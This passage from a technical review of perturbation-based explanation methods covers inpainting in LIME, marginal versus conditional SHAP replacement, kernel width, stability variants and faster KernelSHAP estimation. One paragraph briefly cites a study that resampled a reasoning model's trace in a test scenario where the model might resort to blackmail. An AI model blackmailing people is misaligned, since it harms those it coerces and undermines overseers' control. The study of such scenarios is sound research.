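Agarwal and Nguyen used inpainting to replace removed regions, filling them with a generative network called DeepFill. They applied it to occlusion, LIME and their own simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, and compared the results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Lower values are better for both measures in the table.

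| Method | Localization error, usual filling | Localization error, inpainted | Deletion score, usual filling | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Simplified mask search | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Inpainting slightly improved every method on both measures. Occlusion with grey patches located objects less accurately than a box around the whole photograph, which has a localization error of about 39%. For the mask search, the simplification cut the error from 29.35% to 24.4%, and inpainting cut it by only another 0.4 points.

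Inpainting improves occlusion because it changes the prediction less than a grey patch does when the removed region lies outside the object. A 53-pixel grey square outside the box around the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for inpainted content. Grey patches also disturbed LIME. In a sample of 100,000 of its perturbed images, about a fifth were labelled jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). If nearly every masked image gets a probability close to zero, whichever regions it keeps, the surrogate has little signal to fit and random error determines the scores.

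Inpainters can also fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. DeepFill learned to fill gaps from the surrounding scene. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from an image, it painted convincing scenery, but when they removed the background instead, it spread feathers and beaks across the picture. KernelSHAP gives samples with most of the image removed as much weight as samples with most of it kept, so it relies heavily on images that the inpainter handles badly. Anyone who combines the two should look at a few of those images before trusting the scores.

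Lindl and colleagues repeated the LIME experiment with a newer inpainter, LaMa, and called the resulting method LILI. They found that a better inpainter can restore the object it was supposed to replace. A superpixel rarely covers an object completely, and LaMa painted three rose hips back in from the thin rim left around them. LILI therefore widens each removed region by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

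The next table compares LILI with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, the version by Agarwal and Nguyen. All three explained Inception-v3.

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | Superpixel's average colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
| Distance from real photographs (lower is closer) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score, best widening (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement of rankings over ten runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
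| Seconds per explanation, without widening | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

The distance in the second row is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the internal features that a network computes for two sets of images. By this measure, DeepFill's pictures were further from real photographs than pictures with flat patches, so using a generative model does not guarantee realistic inputs. A small distance is also not enough to make a replacement good, because an inpainter that restored every removed object perfectly would have the smallest distance but hide nothing.

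For the saliency score, the tester crops the photograph to the highest-scoring regions, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it:

saliency score = log(share of the image in the crop, at least 0.05) − log(probability)

A crop that covers 20% of the image and has a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39. LILI's average advantage of 0.19 over LIME is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. This gain is modest, and it was measured on 100 photographs that were also used to choose the best of four widenings.

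The agreement figures contradict the earlier study, in which Agarwal and Nguyen found LIME's maps more alike across random seeds with inpainting than without. Lindl and colleagues instead found LIME's rankings the most repeatable of the three. The two comparisons used different networks, numbers of masks and measures of agreement. Their ordinary fillings also differed. One used grey, and the other used each superpixel's own colour, which probably disturbs the network less. Even in the earlier study, plain LIME was steadier on most pictures of birds and medium-sized objects. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting reduces stability because the content that replaces a superpixel depends on which others are missing. That variation counts as error in a linear surrogate, so LILI may need more masks than LIME for equally stable scores.

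LILI takes nearly three times as long as LIME but makes the same number of model calls. The extra time comes from the inpainter, which adds roughly 8 milliseconds per perturbed image, assuming LIME's usual 1,000 images. Someone who explains a paid model and runs the inpainter on their own hardware therefore pays the same for model calls with either method.

### Values from other data: the model or the data

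For a table, the obvious replacement for one applicant's income is somebody else's income. The difficulty is whose. Marginal replacement, KernelSHAP's default, draws the removed values from other rows without regard to the values that stay. Conditional replacement draws only values that are plausible given the ones that stay. If x<sub>S</sub> stands for the kept values, the two outputs that a mask can produce are

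marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x<sub>S</sub>, other columns from a random row) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub> ]

If we remove the age from a record but keep "retired", marginal replacement may fill in an age of 19. Conditional replacement would mostly fill in ages over 60.

When the columns are independent, both give the same scores. When they are correlated, the scores can differ even for the simplest model. Suppose a model returns a person's waist measurement and ignores their weight. Both are on a scale with an average of 0, their correlation is 0.8, and this person has a value of 1 for each. Marginal replacement gives waist a Shapley value of 1 and weight a value of 0. With conditional replacement, keeping only the weight already yields an expected waist of 0.8, so the output rises from 0 to 0.8:

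| Kept | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.8 |
| Waist | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional Shapley value of weight is (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.40, and that of waist is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.60, so weight receives 40% of the credit even though the model does not use it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so that column's marginal score was zero. When they included it in the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other columns' scores shrank.

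Supporters of marginal replacement think this disqualifies conditional replacement, because an explanation should describe what the model computes, and changing the body mass index doesn't change the model's output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional replacement confuses association with causation, and they recommended marginal replacement for almost every use. For example, if an explanation credits a column that a bank's model ignores, an applicant who was refused a loan may spend a year improving that value without affecting the model's decision.

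Chen and colleagues tested this case with a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by their scores and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. The result was bound to come out this way, though. For a linear model, the marginal score of a column is

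weight × (applicant's value − average)

which is exactly the change that comes from setting that column to the average.

The case for conditional replacement starts from the point, made in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021), that machine learning promises reliable outputs only for inputs that resemble the training data. Perturbed inputs may be improbable or impossible, and there is little reason to care how a model classifies a case that can never occur. Aas, Jullum and Løland, whose position *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes, add that in risk management such inputs can lead to implausibly large scores for strongly correlated columns. On this view, it is correct to give credit to body mass index, because someone who knows only that value can already predict part of the model's output.

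Conditional scores can credit features that the model ignores but that are correlated with ones it uses, which is useful when the model is merely a tool for studying the world. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because the dropped genes got some credit back. Conditional scores can also show that a model reconstructs a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, from other columns after the attribute has been removed, although checking the correlations directly would reveal this too.

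Conditional replacement needs a second model that describes how the columns depend on one another, and any mistake in that model affects the scores. Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution, and Wang and colleagues used probabilistic circuits, a type of model that makes conditional averages easy to calculate. For the 1,000 genes, the preparatory calculation took six hours on a laptop. An elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, took seconds to fit, and its marginal scores also identified more of the true genes than the lasso's.

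Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and that marginal replacement suits most explanations because they are meant to explain the model. This is sensible, but their experiments used linear models, in which a column has the same effect everywhere and an impossible row does no harm. The experiments therefore don't answer the objection about impossible inputs, which is most serious for neural networks and forests. Anyone who uses marginal replacement with those models should at least check how many of the perturbed rows could exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that keeps the marginal definition but allows only realistic combinations.

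An inpainter that fills a removed region with what usually appears next to the kept pixels is a rough form of conditional replacement, so the same dispute applies to images. Suppose the inpainter restores either black sheep whenever the other is visible, because sheep usually appear in flocks in its training images. Removing one sheep then leaves the probability at 0.90, and both occlusion scores fall from 0.10 to zero. These scores correctly reflect that one sheep makes the other likely in the data, but they don't show a user what the classifier does when a sheep is gone.

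### Deleting, masking and resampling text

Deleting a word from a text and closing the gap still replaces the original sentence with a shorter one, and the model may react to its changed meaning or broken grammar. The explainer can instead mark the gap with a mask token. This works well for language models that learned to fill in blanks marked with that token, but a model that has never seen it will process it as an unfamiliar string.

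For longer passages, a better option is to let the model write the replacement. Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and a user may want to know which of its sentences led to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared two ways of changing such traces in a scenario where a model might resort to blackmail. Sentences from outside, either handwritten or copied from other traces, had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model itself generated at that point had larger effects that were more clearly in one direction. Strange replacements tend to exaggerate a region's importance in photographs, but here they made the reasoning look less important than it was.

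Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned resampling into a way of scoring every sentence. Their procedure for one sentence is as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, each time to a final answer.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose opening sentence differs in meaning from the original.
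4. Score the sentence by how far apart the two distributions of final answers are.

The third step is necessary because the model often restates the same thought in other words, which doesn't show what would happen without that thought. Bogdan and colleagues use embeddings to compare meanings, and they measure the distance between the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

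One study used resampling, which lets the model carry on writing from a given point, to score the sentences in 20 reasoning traces. The traces came from a 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek R1, working on ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, scored calculations highest. The results differ because the methods put different things in place of the rest of the trace. Forcing an answer replaces it with nothing, so the sentence where the result appears gets the credit. With resampling, a calculation that the plan had already made inevitable will appear again, so it gets little credit.

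In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, jumped. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

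Resampling is expensive. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Each sentence needs only 100 new continuations, because those sampled after one sentence are reused as those sampled before the next. If a continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, it averages 2,100 tokens, so resampling takes 210,000 generated tokens per sentence and 30 million per trace. At $1 per million tokens, that costs 21 cents per sentence and $30 per trace. Bogdan and colleagues lowered the cost somewhat by leaving out the sentences after the point where the answer no longer changed.

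The filter may also leave too few of a hundred continuations. If 90 of them begin by repeating the original thought, only ten show what happens without it, and the standard error of a 50% share of correct answers rises from 5 to 16 percentage points. The sentences that the model most often repeats are therefore the hardest to score. As with the two sheep, if a trace contains two independent routes to the answer, replacing a sentence in one leaves the other intact. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet fully deal with this.

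## Choosing the masks, the kernel width and the number of samples

After choosing the regions and the replacement content, a LIME user must decide how to draw the masks, how much weight each one gets in the regression, and how many to draw. The first two are definition settings. The number of masks is mainly a precision setting, although it can also change the expected scores if the regression includes a penalty.

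### The kernel width takes LIME from an average to occlusion

The kernel width is the σ in LIME's mask weight, exp(−D²/σ²). With cosine distance, a mask that keeps s of d regions lies at this distance from the unaltered input:

D = 1 − √(s / d)

In the photograph with two black sheep (A and B) and a patch of grass (C), the distance D is 0.18 for a mask that removes one region, 0.42 for a mask that removes two and 1 for the empty mask. At σ = 0.25, these masks have weights of 0.58, 0.06 and almost zero, and the intact photograph has a weight of 1. The table shows the scores from a regression with all eight masks and no penalty.

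| Kernel width σ | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

The widest kernel reproduces LIME's equal-weight scores. The narrowest reproduces the occlusion scores, because it gives almost no weight to masks that remove more than one region. The table contains no random error, so the fourfold difference comes from the width alone. A wide kernel is suited to finding out how much a sheep matters across many altered versions of the photograph, and a narrow one to finding out what would happen if only that sheep disappeared.

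At intermediate kernel widths, the grass gets a small score even though the classifier ignores it. The weights depend on how many regions a mask keeps, so among the most heavily weighted masks, those without the grass usually contain both sheep. The linear surrogate cannot match the effects of both sheep, and the regression assigns part of this misfit to the grass. Sampling more masks would not remove this error.

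The kernel width affects only the regression, so a user who has saved the model's outputs can refit the surrogate at several widths without running the model again. If the main regions keep their order at every width, the choice of width matters little for that input.

### Why LIME is often less local than its name

Most of LIME's masks can be far from the original image, even though the explanation is meant to be local. The LIME library's image explainer keeps each superpixel with probability one half. With 50 superpixels, a typical mask removes 25 of them, and the chance that a mask keeps 45 or more is about 2 in a billion. Among 1,000 masks, the one that keeps the most superpixels usually keeps only about 36.

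The kernel can only weight masks that the program draws. The next table shows how it weights 1,000 random masks of 50 regions using cosine distance.

| Kernel width σ | Average number of regions kept, after weighting | Effective number of masks |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 25.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 26.5 | 840 |
| 0.15 | 28.6 | 410 |
| 0.1 | 31.5 | 74 |

At σ = 0.25, the weighting raises the average number of regions kept from 25 to only 26.5. The LIME library uses this width for images by default, but it takes the square root of the published weight, which makes its kernel as wide as σ = 0.35 in the formula above. An image explanation with the default settings therefore mostly describes how the model responds to photographs with about half their content missing.

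Ribeiro and colleagues' published sampling rule makes every number of kept regions equally likely, so about 12% of the masks keep at least 45 of 50 regions. After weighting with σ = 0.1, masks drawn this way keep 45 regions on average, compared with 31.5 when the program samples each region independently. Two programs can therefore estimate different quantities even if they use the same kernel width and number of masks.

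### A narrow kernel wastes most of the masks

The last column of the table gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted masks that would give the same precision. If w is the weight of a mask, then

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the eight masks of the sheep photograph at σ = 0.25, the weights add up to 2.92 and their squares to 2.03, so the effective sample size is 2.92² / 2.03 = 4.2. It would be 8 if all the weights were equal and 1 if one mask had all the weight.

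In the example with 50 regions, narrowing the kernel from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces the effective sample size from 840 to 74. The user still makes 1,000 model calls, but the regression estimates 50 scores and a base value from the equivalent of 74 masks. Getting back to 840 would take about 11 times as many calls. At σ = 0.05, a mask that keeps 36 regions has more than four times the weight of one that keeps 35, so a few masks determine the result.

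The LIME library fits the final surrogate by ridge regression, which adds the sum of the squared scores to the error it minimises. This penalty can shrink the scores substantially when the kernel is narrow. With 1,000 masks, the weights add up to about 266 at σ = 0.25, and the penalty has little effect. At σ = 0.1, they add up to about 2, and the penalty shrinks the scores to roughly a third of their size. Drawing more masks would then make the scores larger on average, so the number of masks partly defines what is being estimated. A user can avoid this by turning the penalty off or by rescaling the weights to add up to the number of masks.

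### What LIME converges to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what LIME's scores for tabular data converge to as the number of samples grows. According to *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026), Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's slopes, but also that changing one parameter of LIME can make an important feature's coefficient drop to zero.

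Their analysis covers LIME's usual procedure for tables, which first sorts numeric values into bins. A simpler version makes the role of the neighbourhood easier to see. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied C-LIME, which leaves out the bins, the kernel and the penalty. It draws perturbed inputs from a normal distribution centred on the original, so most of them are already close by, and fits an ordinary linear regression. If a is such an input and σ is now the standard deviation of the draws, the score of feature i converges to

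score(i) = cov(a<sub>i</sub>, f(a)) / σ² = average slope of f along feature i

C-LIME estimates the model's average slope over the whole neighbourhood without computing gradients. The gradient method SmoothGrad averages the slopes directly, so the two methods converge to the same explanation.

Positive and negative slopes can cancel when C-LIME averages them. Suppose a model with one feature returns x³ − 3x and we explain its output at x = 0. The slope is −3 there, but positive where x is below −1 or above 1. The average slope is 3σ² − 3, so C-LIME gives −2.25 at σ = 0.5 and 9 at σ = 2. At σ = 1 it gives zero, and a user would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its only feature.

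A wide neighbourhood can also give credit to features that play no part in the prediction. One of Amoukou and Brunel's test models switches between two rules. If the sixth feature is negative, the output is twice the second feature, and otherwise it is five times the fourth. For an input whose sixth feature is −1, only the second feature matters locally, but some perturbed inputs cross the switch. C-LIME would converge to these scores:

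| Standard deviation of the draws | Second feature (in use) | Fourth feature (not in use) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.54 |

At a standard deviation of 2, the feature that the prediction does not use ranks above the one it does. The unused feature's credit nearly disappears in this example when the neighbourhood is small, so the width contributes at least as much as the method, although Amoukou and Brunel regard this kind of credit as a fundamental limitation of LIME that remains even with independent features and no estimation error. However, a user who doesn't know where the model switches rules can't tell how small the neighbourhood needs to be.

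Making the neighbourhood smaller weakens C-LIME's theoretical guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit on how much its explanation can change between two nearby inputs, and halving σ doubles that limit. Their bound on the number of samples also rises at small widths, by a factor of up to 64 each time σ halves. In their experiments, however, explanations converged with fewer samples when the neighbourhood was smaller. A likely reason is that the bound has to cover models with sudden jumps, whereas a smooth model is almost linear at close range, so a linear surrogate fits it with little error. A random forest's output is a series of steps, so this advantage may not apply to it.

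### Halving the width on credit data

Amoukou and Brunel measured the effect of the kernel width on the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 applicants by 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and used LIME to explain its predictions for the rest at two widths: the median distance between two applicants, which is a common rule of thumb, and half that distance. About 20% of the coefficients changed sign between the two widths, so the same feature appeared to help an applicant at one width and hurt them at the other.

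Halving σ is more than the slight change they describe, because it raises every weight to the fourth power. A perturbed applicant's weight of 0.5, for example, drops to 0.06. The rule of thumb is also a poor guide to locality, because a neighbourhood as wide as the distance between two arbitrary applicants covers much of the dataset.

Some of the sign changes may be random error. A coefficient close to zero can change sign when LIME runs again with another seed, and the comparison doesn't separate those changes from effects of the width. The relevant baseline would be the share of coefficients that change sign between two runs at the same width. Still, an applicant who receives only one of these explanations can't tell which signs would stay the same at a different width.

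### S-LIME, BayesLIME, GLIME and DLIME

Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME to make its explanations more stable, and they work in quite different ways.

S-LIME decides how many perturbed inputs to draw while it runs. According to Amoukou and Brunel, it uses the statistical behaviour of large samples to find the smallest number that gives a stable result. It therefore makes few calls for easy inputs and many for hard ones. The program still needs an upper limit on the number of masks, because some rankings never become stable. The two sheep, for example, have exactly equal scores, so no number of masks can establish which comes first.

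BayesLIME reports an uncertainty interval around each score. If the intervals of two regions overlap widely, the user knows not to rely on their order. The interval covers only the random error at the chosen settings, though. For the sheep photograph it would close in on 0.40 with a very wide kernel and on 0.10 with a very narrow one, and neither interval would hint at the other value. (BayLIME, a different method with a similar name, adds prior beliefs about the scores to the regression. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, warn that incorrect priors can bias the result.)

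GLIME moves the kernel into the sampling, so that the program draws nearby masks more often instead of drawing distant ones and then ignoring them. For a photograph, this can work as follows:

1. Multiply the probability of each possible number of kept regions by the kernel weight of such a mask.
2. Draw the number of regions to keep in proportion to these products.
3. Choose that many regions at random and call the model.
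4. Fit the surrogate with equal weights.

Apart from the effect of any penalty, the regression converges to the same scores as before, but all the masks now have equal weight. In the example with 50 regions and σ = 0.1, the effective sample size rises from 74 to 1,000 for the same number of calls, which reduces the random error by a factor of about 3.7. C-LIME uses the same idea for numeric features. If the user also picks a different sampling distribution, the scores converge to different values.

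DLIME removes the randomness by grouping similar rows with hierarchical clustering and using the clusters to choose its sample, so repeated runs on the same data give the same explanation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that it may miss subtle patterns in the model. The sample also depends on the dataset and on how the algorithm forms the clusters, and repeated runs don't reveal this source of variation as they do with random sampling.

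### A stable explanation can still be wrong

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared surrogates for explaining a neural network on eight tabular datasets. One surrogate was LIME's usual linear regression. Another was a neural decision tree, which starts as an ordinary decision tree and replaces its yes-or-no splits with gradual ones that further training can adjust. They measured stability by the average cosine similarity of explanations from repeated runs, and fidelity by the surrogate's R².

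| Dataset | Stability, linear | R², linear | Stability, neural tree | R², neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.886 | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.990 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, the linear explanations were practically identical from run to run but accounted for less than a third of the variation. They were stable because the surrogate could only fit a straight line. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos make this point about most other LIME variants, which change the sampling or weighting but keep a linear surrogate. However, a more flexible surrogate isn't always better, since the neural tree fitted worse than the linear surrogate on Ames Housing.

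They also suggest that lower stability can be useful because varied explanations increase the chance of finding a faithful one. That helps only someone who runs the method many times and can recognise the best result, since a single run produces an arbitrary one of those explanations.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos chose cosine similarity to check whether the relative order of the features stays the same, but their stability figures can miss a change in order when one score is much larger than the others. If one run gives three features scores of 1, 0.03 and 0.01 and the next gives 1, 0.01 and 0.03, the second and third features have swapped places, but the cosine similarity is still 0.9996.

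Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found a similar contrast on 32 datasets. When they changed the inputs slightly, LIME's explanations generally changed less than KernelSHAP's. But LIME's faithfulness, measured by changing features and observing the effect on the prediction, varied the most of the three methods they tested, with a standard deviation of 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. They suspect this is due to locality settings such as the kernel width, which they set to 0.1.

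Their suspicion is reasonable, because distances grow with the number of columns. The datasets averaged about 93 features. If a perturbation moved each of 93 normalised features by 0.1, the squared Euclidean distance would be 0.93 and LIME's published formula would give a weight of exp(−93), or about 4 × 10<sup>−41</sup>. Pereira and colleagues used ridge regression, whose penalty pushes all scores towards zero when the weights are that small. These scores could look steady from one input to the next because they contain little information about the model.

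### Checking one explanation with several seeds

The simplest check is to run the explainer about ten times with the same settings but different seeds. If a run takes 5,000 calls, the check takes 50,000. If that is too many, the user can split the 5,000 recorded masks from one run into ten groups of 500 and fit a surrogate to each, which needs no further calls. Each small explanation will have about three times the random error of the full one, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this check overstates how much full runs would vary. If the user does make ten full runs, reporting their average is better than reporting any single run.

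Rank correlation summarises how well two runs agree on the order of n features. If r is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two runs and there are no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σr² / [ n × (n² − 1) ]

For the 12 census features in Patel's experiment, the median rank correlation of 0.944 between two LIME runs corresponds to Σr² = 16, which is the result if two pairs of features, each two ranks apart, trade places. The formula gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, so a user should also compare the top features directly. In Patel's runs, the median overlap of the top three features was complete for both LIME and KernelSHAP, and LIME's runs typically disagreed further down the list. The differences between LIME maps from different seeds in Bansal and colleagues' study suggest that explanations of photographs can be less stable.

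### Comparing a change with the seed noise

Someone who changes a setting and sees different scores needs to know whether the setting caused the difference. Patel varied how coarsely the data recorded a person's age and compared each change in the scores with the seed-noise floor, the typical difference between two runs that differ only in their seed. The table shows the median change in the score for age divided by the explainer's own floor.

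| Recording of age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bins of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 bins of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 bins of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 bins with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 bins with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 bins with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its floor in all six cases, while LIME's did so in only two. Without the floor for comparison, a reader would have taken all six LIME changes to be real and large enough to matter.

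The ratio can be as low as 0.06 because Patel used the same seed before and after changing the age column. Both LIME runs therefore had the same perturbations, and most of their random error cancelled, whereas the floor compares runs with different seeds. An effect with a ratio below 1 is smaller than the noise but can still be real. When testing a setting, running both versions on the same masks isolates the setting's effect, and comparing that effect with the floor shows whether a user with a single run would notice it.

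Checking the surrogate's fit would not have revealed the change. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 however age was recorded, even at the coarsest level, where the score for age had clearly changed.

### How far down the ranking is reliable

A user often wants to know how many of the top features can be trusted to be in the right order. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose k-stability for this purpose. They run an explainer 50 times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure how far two distributions p and q are apart:

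distance = 1 − (area under both curves / area under either curve)

The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. The explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose pairwise distances all reach a threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. If two features' scores vary normally with the same standard deviation, their averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to reach that threshold. At that separation, a single run would put the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

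Suppose four regions average 0.40, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10 over many runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first and second are five standard deviations apart, but the second and third are one apart, so k is 2. Even so, the third region will often rank above the second. The definition doesn't account for this because it compares the top k features only with one another. A cautious reader should therefore trust only the first k − 1 places, unless the whole ranking is stable.

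Conti and colleagues also describe a check for groups that compares every feature inside a set with every feature outside it. In the example, the first three regions are clearly separate from the fourth, even though the second and third are not separate from each other. On a dataset about customers who leave a company, LIME's top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of the inputs, while its top four did so for only about 30%. Naming a larger set of features without ranking them can therefore be safer than naming a smaller one.

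In tests on 50 inputs from each of four datasets, KernelSHAP usually reached a higher k than LIME with the same number of samples. When the model was a random forest, KernelSHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for all the inputs from two datasets, 96% of those from the third and 74% of those from the fourth. KernelSHAP's task is easy on tables with few columns, as in Patel's experiment, so the result may not hold for photographs.

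Fewer than 50 runs usually gave similar results, although using only five exaggerated the distances on one dataset. Conti and colleagues also point out that a completely unfaithful method can reach the maximum k, so k-stability is not enough without a fidelity check.

### The settings in recent use

Recent papers use LIME with very different numbers of samples. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model matches a social media post with a claim that fact-checkers have already examined, and its listed configuration uses 90 samples. Patel's configuration uses 5,000. By the square-root law, the larger number would give about a seventh of the random error on the same task.

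| Source | Input | Samples | Kernel width | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kriš and colleagues | Posts and claims | 90 | 750 | Euclidean |
| Pereira and colleagues | Table rows | 200 | 0.1 | – |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, for one plot | Two columns of wine data | 800 | – | Euclidean |
| LIME library, default | Images | 1,000 | 0.25 | Cosine |
| LIME library, default | Table rows | 5,000 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | Euclidean |
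| Patel | Rows with 12 columns | 5,000 | – | – |

Kernel widths for different distances cannot be compared directly because the distances have different scales. A mask that keeps 25 of 50 regions has a cosine distance of 0.29 from the original and a Euclidean distance of 5. With cosine distance and σ = 0.25, its weight is 0.25. Euclidean distance gives the same weight when σ is about 4.3. With σ = 0.25, the Euclidean weight is exp(−400), which is effectively zero.

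The same problem can make a search over widths pointless. Kriš and colleagues searched over widths of 450 and 750 and over cosine and Euclidean distance. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so with either width every sample has a weight of at least 0.9999 and the kernel has almost no effect. OptiLIME, which searches for a width automatically, also needs a range of widths that suits the distance. Readers can judge how local a paper's explanations are, whatever distance it used, if it reports the effective sample size and the weighted average share of regions kept along with the width.

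## Getting an explanation with fewer model calls

Halving the random error normally takes four times as many masks. An explainer can reach the same error with fewer calls by choosing better masks, assuming that most regions don't matter, or learning from other inputs. Explaining only some inputs also saves calls.

Faster estimators don't correct a poor choice of regions or replacement content. With the weak blur, each black sheep had a Shapley value of 0.20 instead of 0.40, and a faster estimator would reach the same 0.20 with fewer model calls. Studies of these estimators fix the regions and the replacement first, then measure how far the estimates are from the exact Shapley values, so a small error doesn't show that the values themselves are useful.

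### Pairing each mask with its complement

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, call the model on each random mask and on its complement, which keeps exactly the regions that the mask removes. Suppose KernelSHAP already has the outputs for the full and the empty sheep photograph, so the three scores must add up to 0.80. A mask that keeps only sheep A raises the output by 0.70, so the regression would give A a score of 0.70 from this mask alone. The complement keeps B and the grass and also raises the output by 0.70, which leaves 0.10 for A. With both masks, the regression gives A a score of 0.40, its exact Shapley value.

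Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works by splitting the output into two parts:

odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2

even(S) = [ v(S) + v(complement of S) ] / 2

The even part is the same for a mask and its complement, and it contributes nothing to any Shapley value. It can still add error to the regression's estimates when masks aren't paired. Pairing removes this error because the regression then fits the two parts separately. In the sheep photograph, the odd part is −0.40 with no sheep, 0 with one and 0.40 with both. A linear surrogate fits these values perfectly, although it can't fit the outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues report that paired KernelSHAP recovers the Shapley values exactly whenever no more than two regions interact at a time.

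Covert and Lee measured how much pairing reduces the number of samples KernelSHAP needs, using 100 predictions from each of four datasets. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 times as many samples to reach the same error on gene data, 14 times as many on credit data and 9 times as many on average. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing benefits KernelSHAP. Many users already benefit, because the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP pairs its masks, as Musco and Witter note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024).

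Pairing each mask with its complement works well when the kernel gives both the same weight, as the Shapley kernel does. In LIME with a narrow kernel, pairing would waste half of the calls, because the complement of a nearly full mask is nearly empty and gets almost no weight. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing doesn't always help even for Shapley values, since a pair contains less independent information than two separate masks. But in their tests, pairing did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset.

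### Stopping when the error is small enough

A fixed number of masks is too many for some inputs and too few for others. Covert and Lee therefore estimate the error while KernelSHAP runs and stop when

largest standard error < t × (highest score − lowest score)

with t set to 0.01, for example. To estimate the error, the program calculates several independent explanations from small batches of masks, measures how much they differ, and scales the result to the total number of masks. It can also forecast how long the run will take:

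masks needed ≈ masks so far × (current ratio / t)²

Suppose the scores range from 0 to 0.40 after 500 masks and the largest standard error is 0.02. The ratio of that error to the range is 0.05, so reaching t = 0.01 would take about 500 × 25 = 12,500 masks, and reaching t = 0.02 would take about 3,100. In Covert and Lee's tests, such forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as the masks accumulated.

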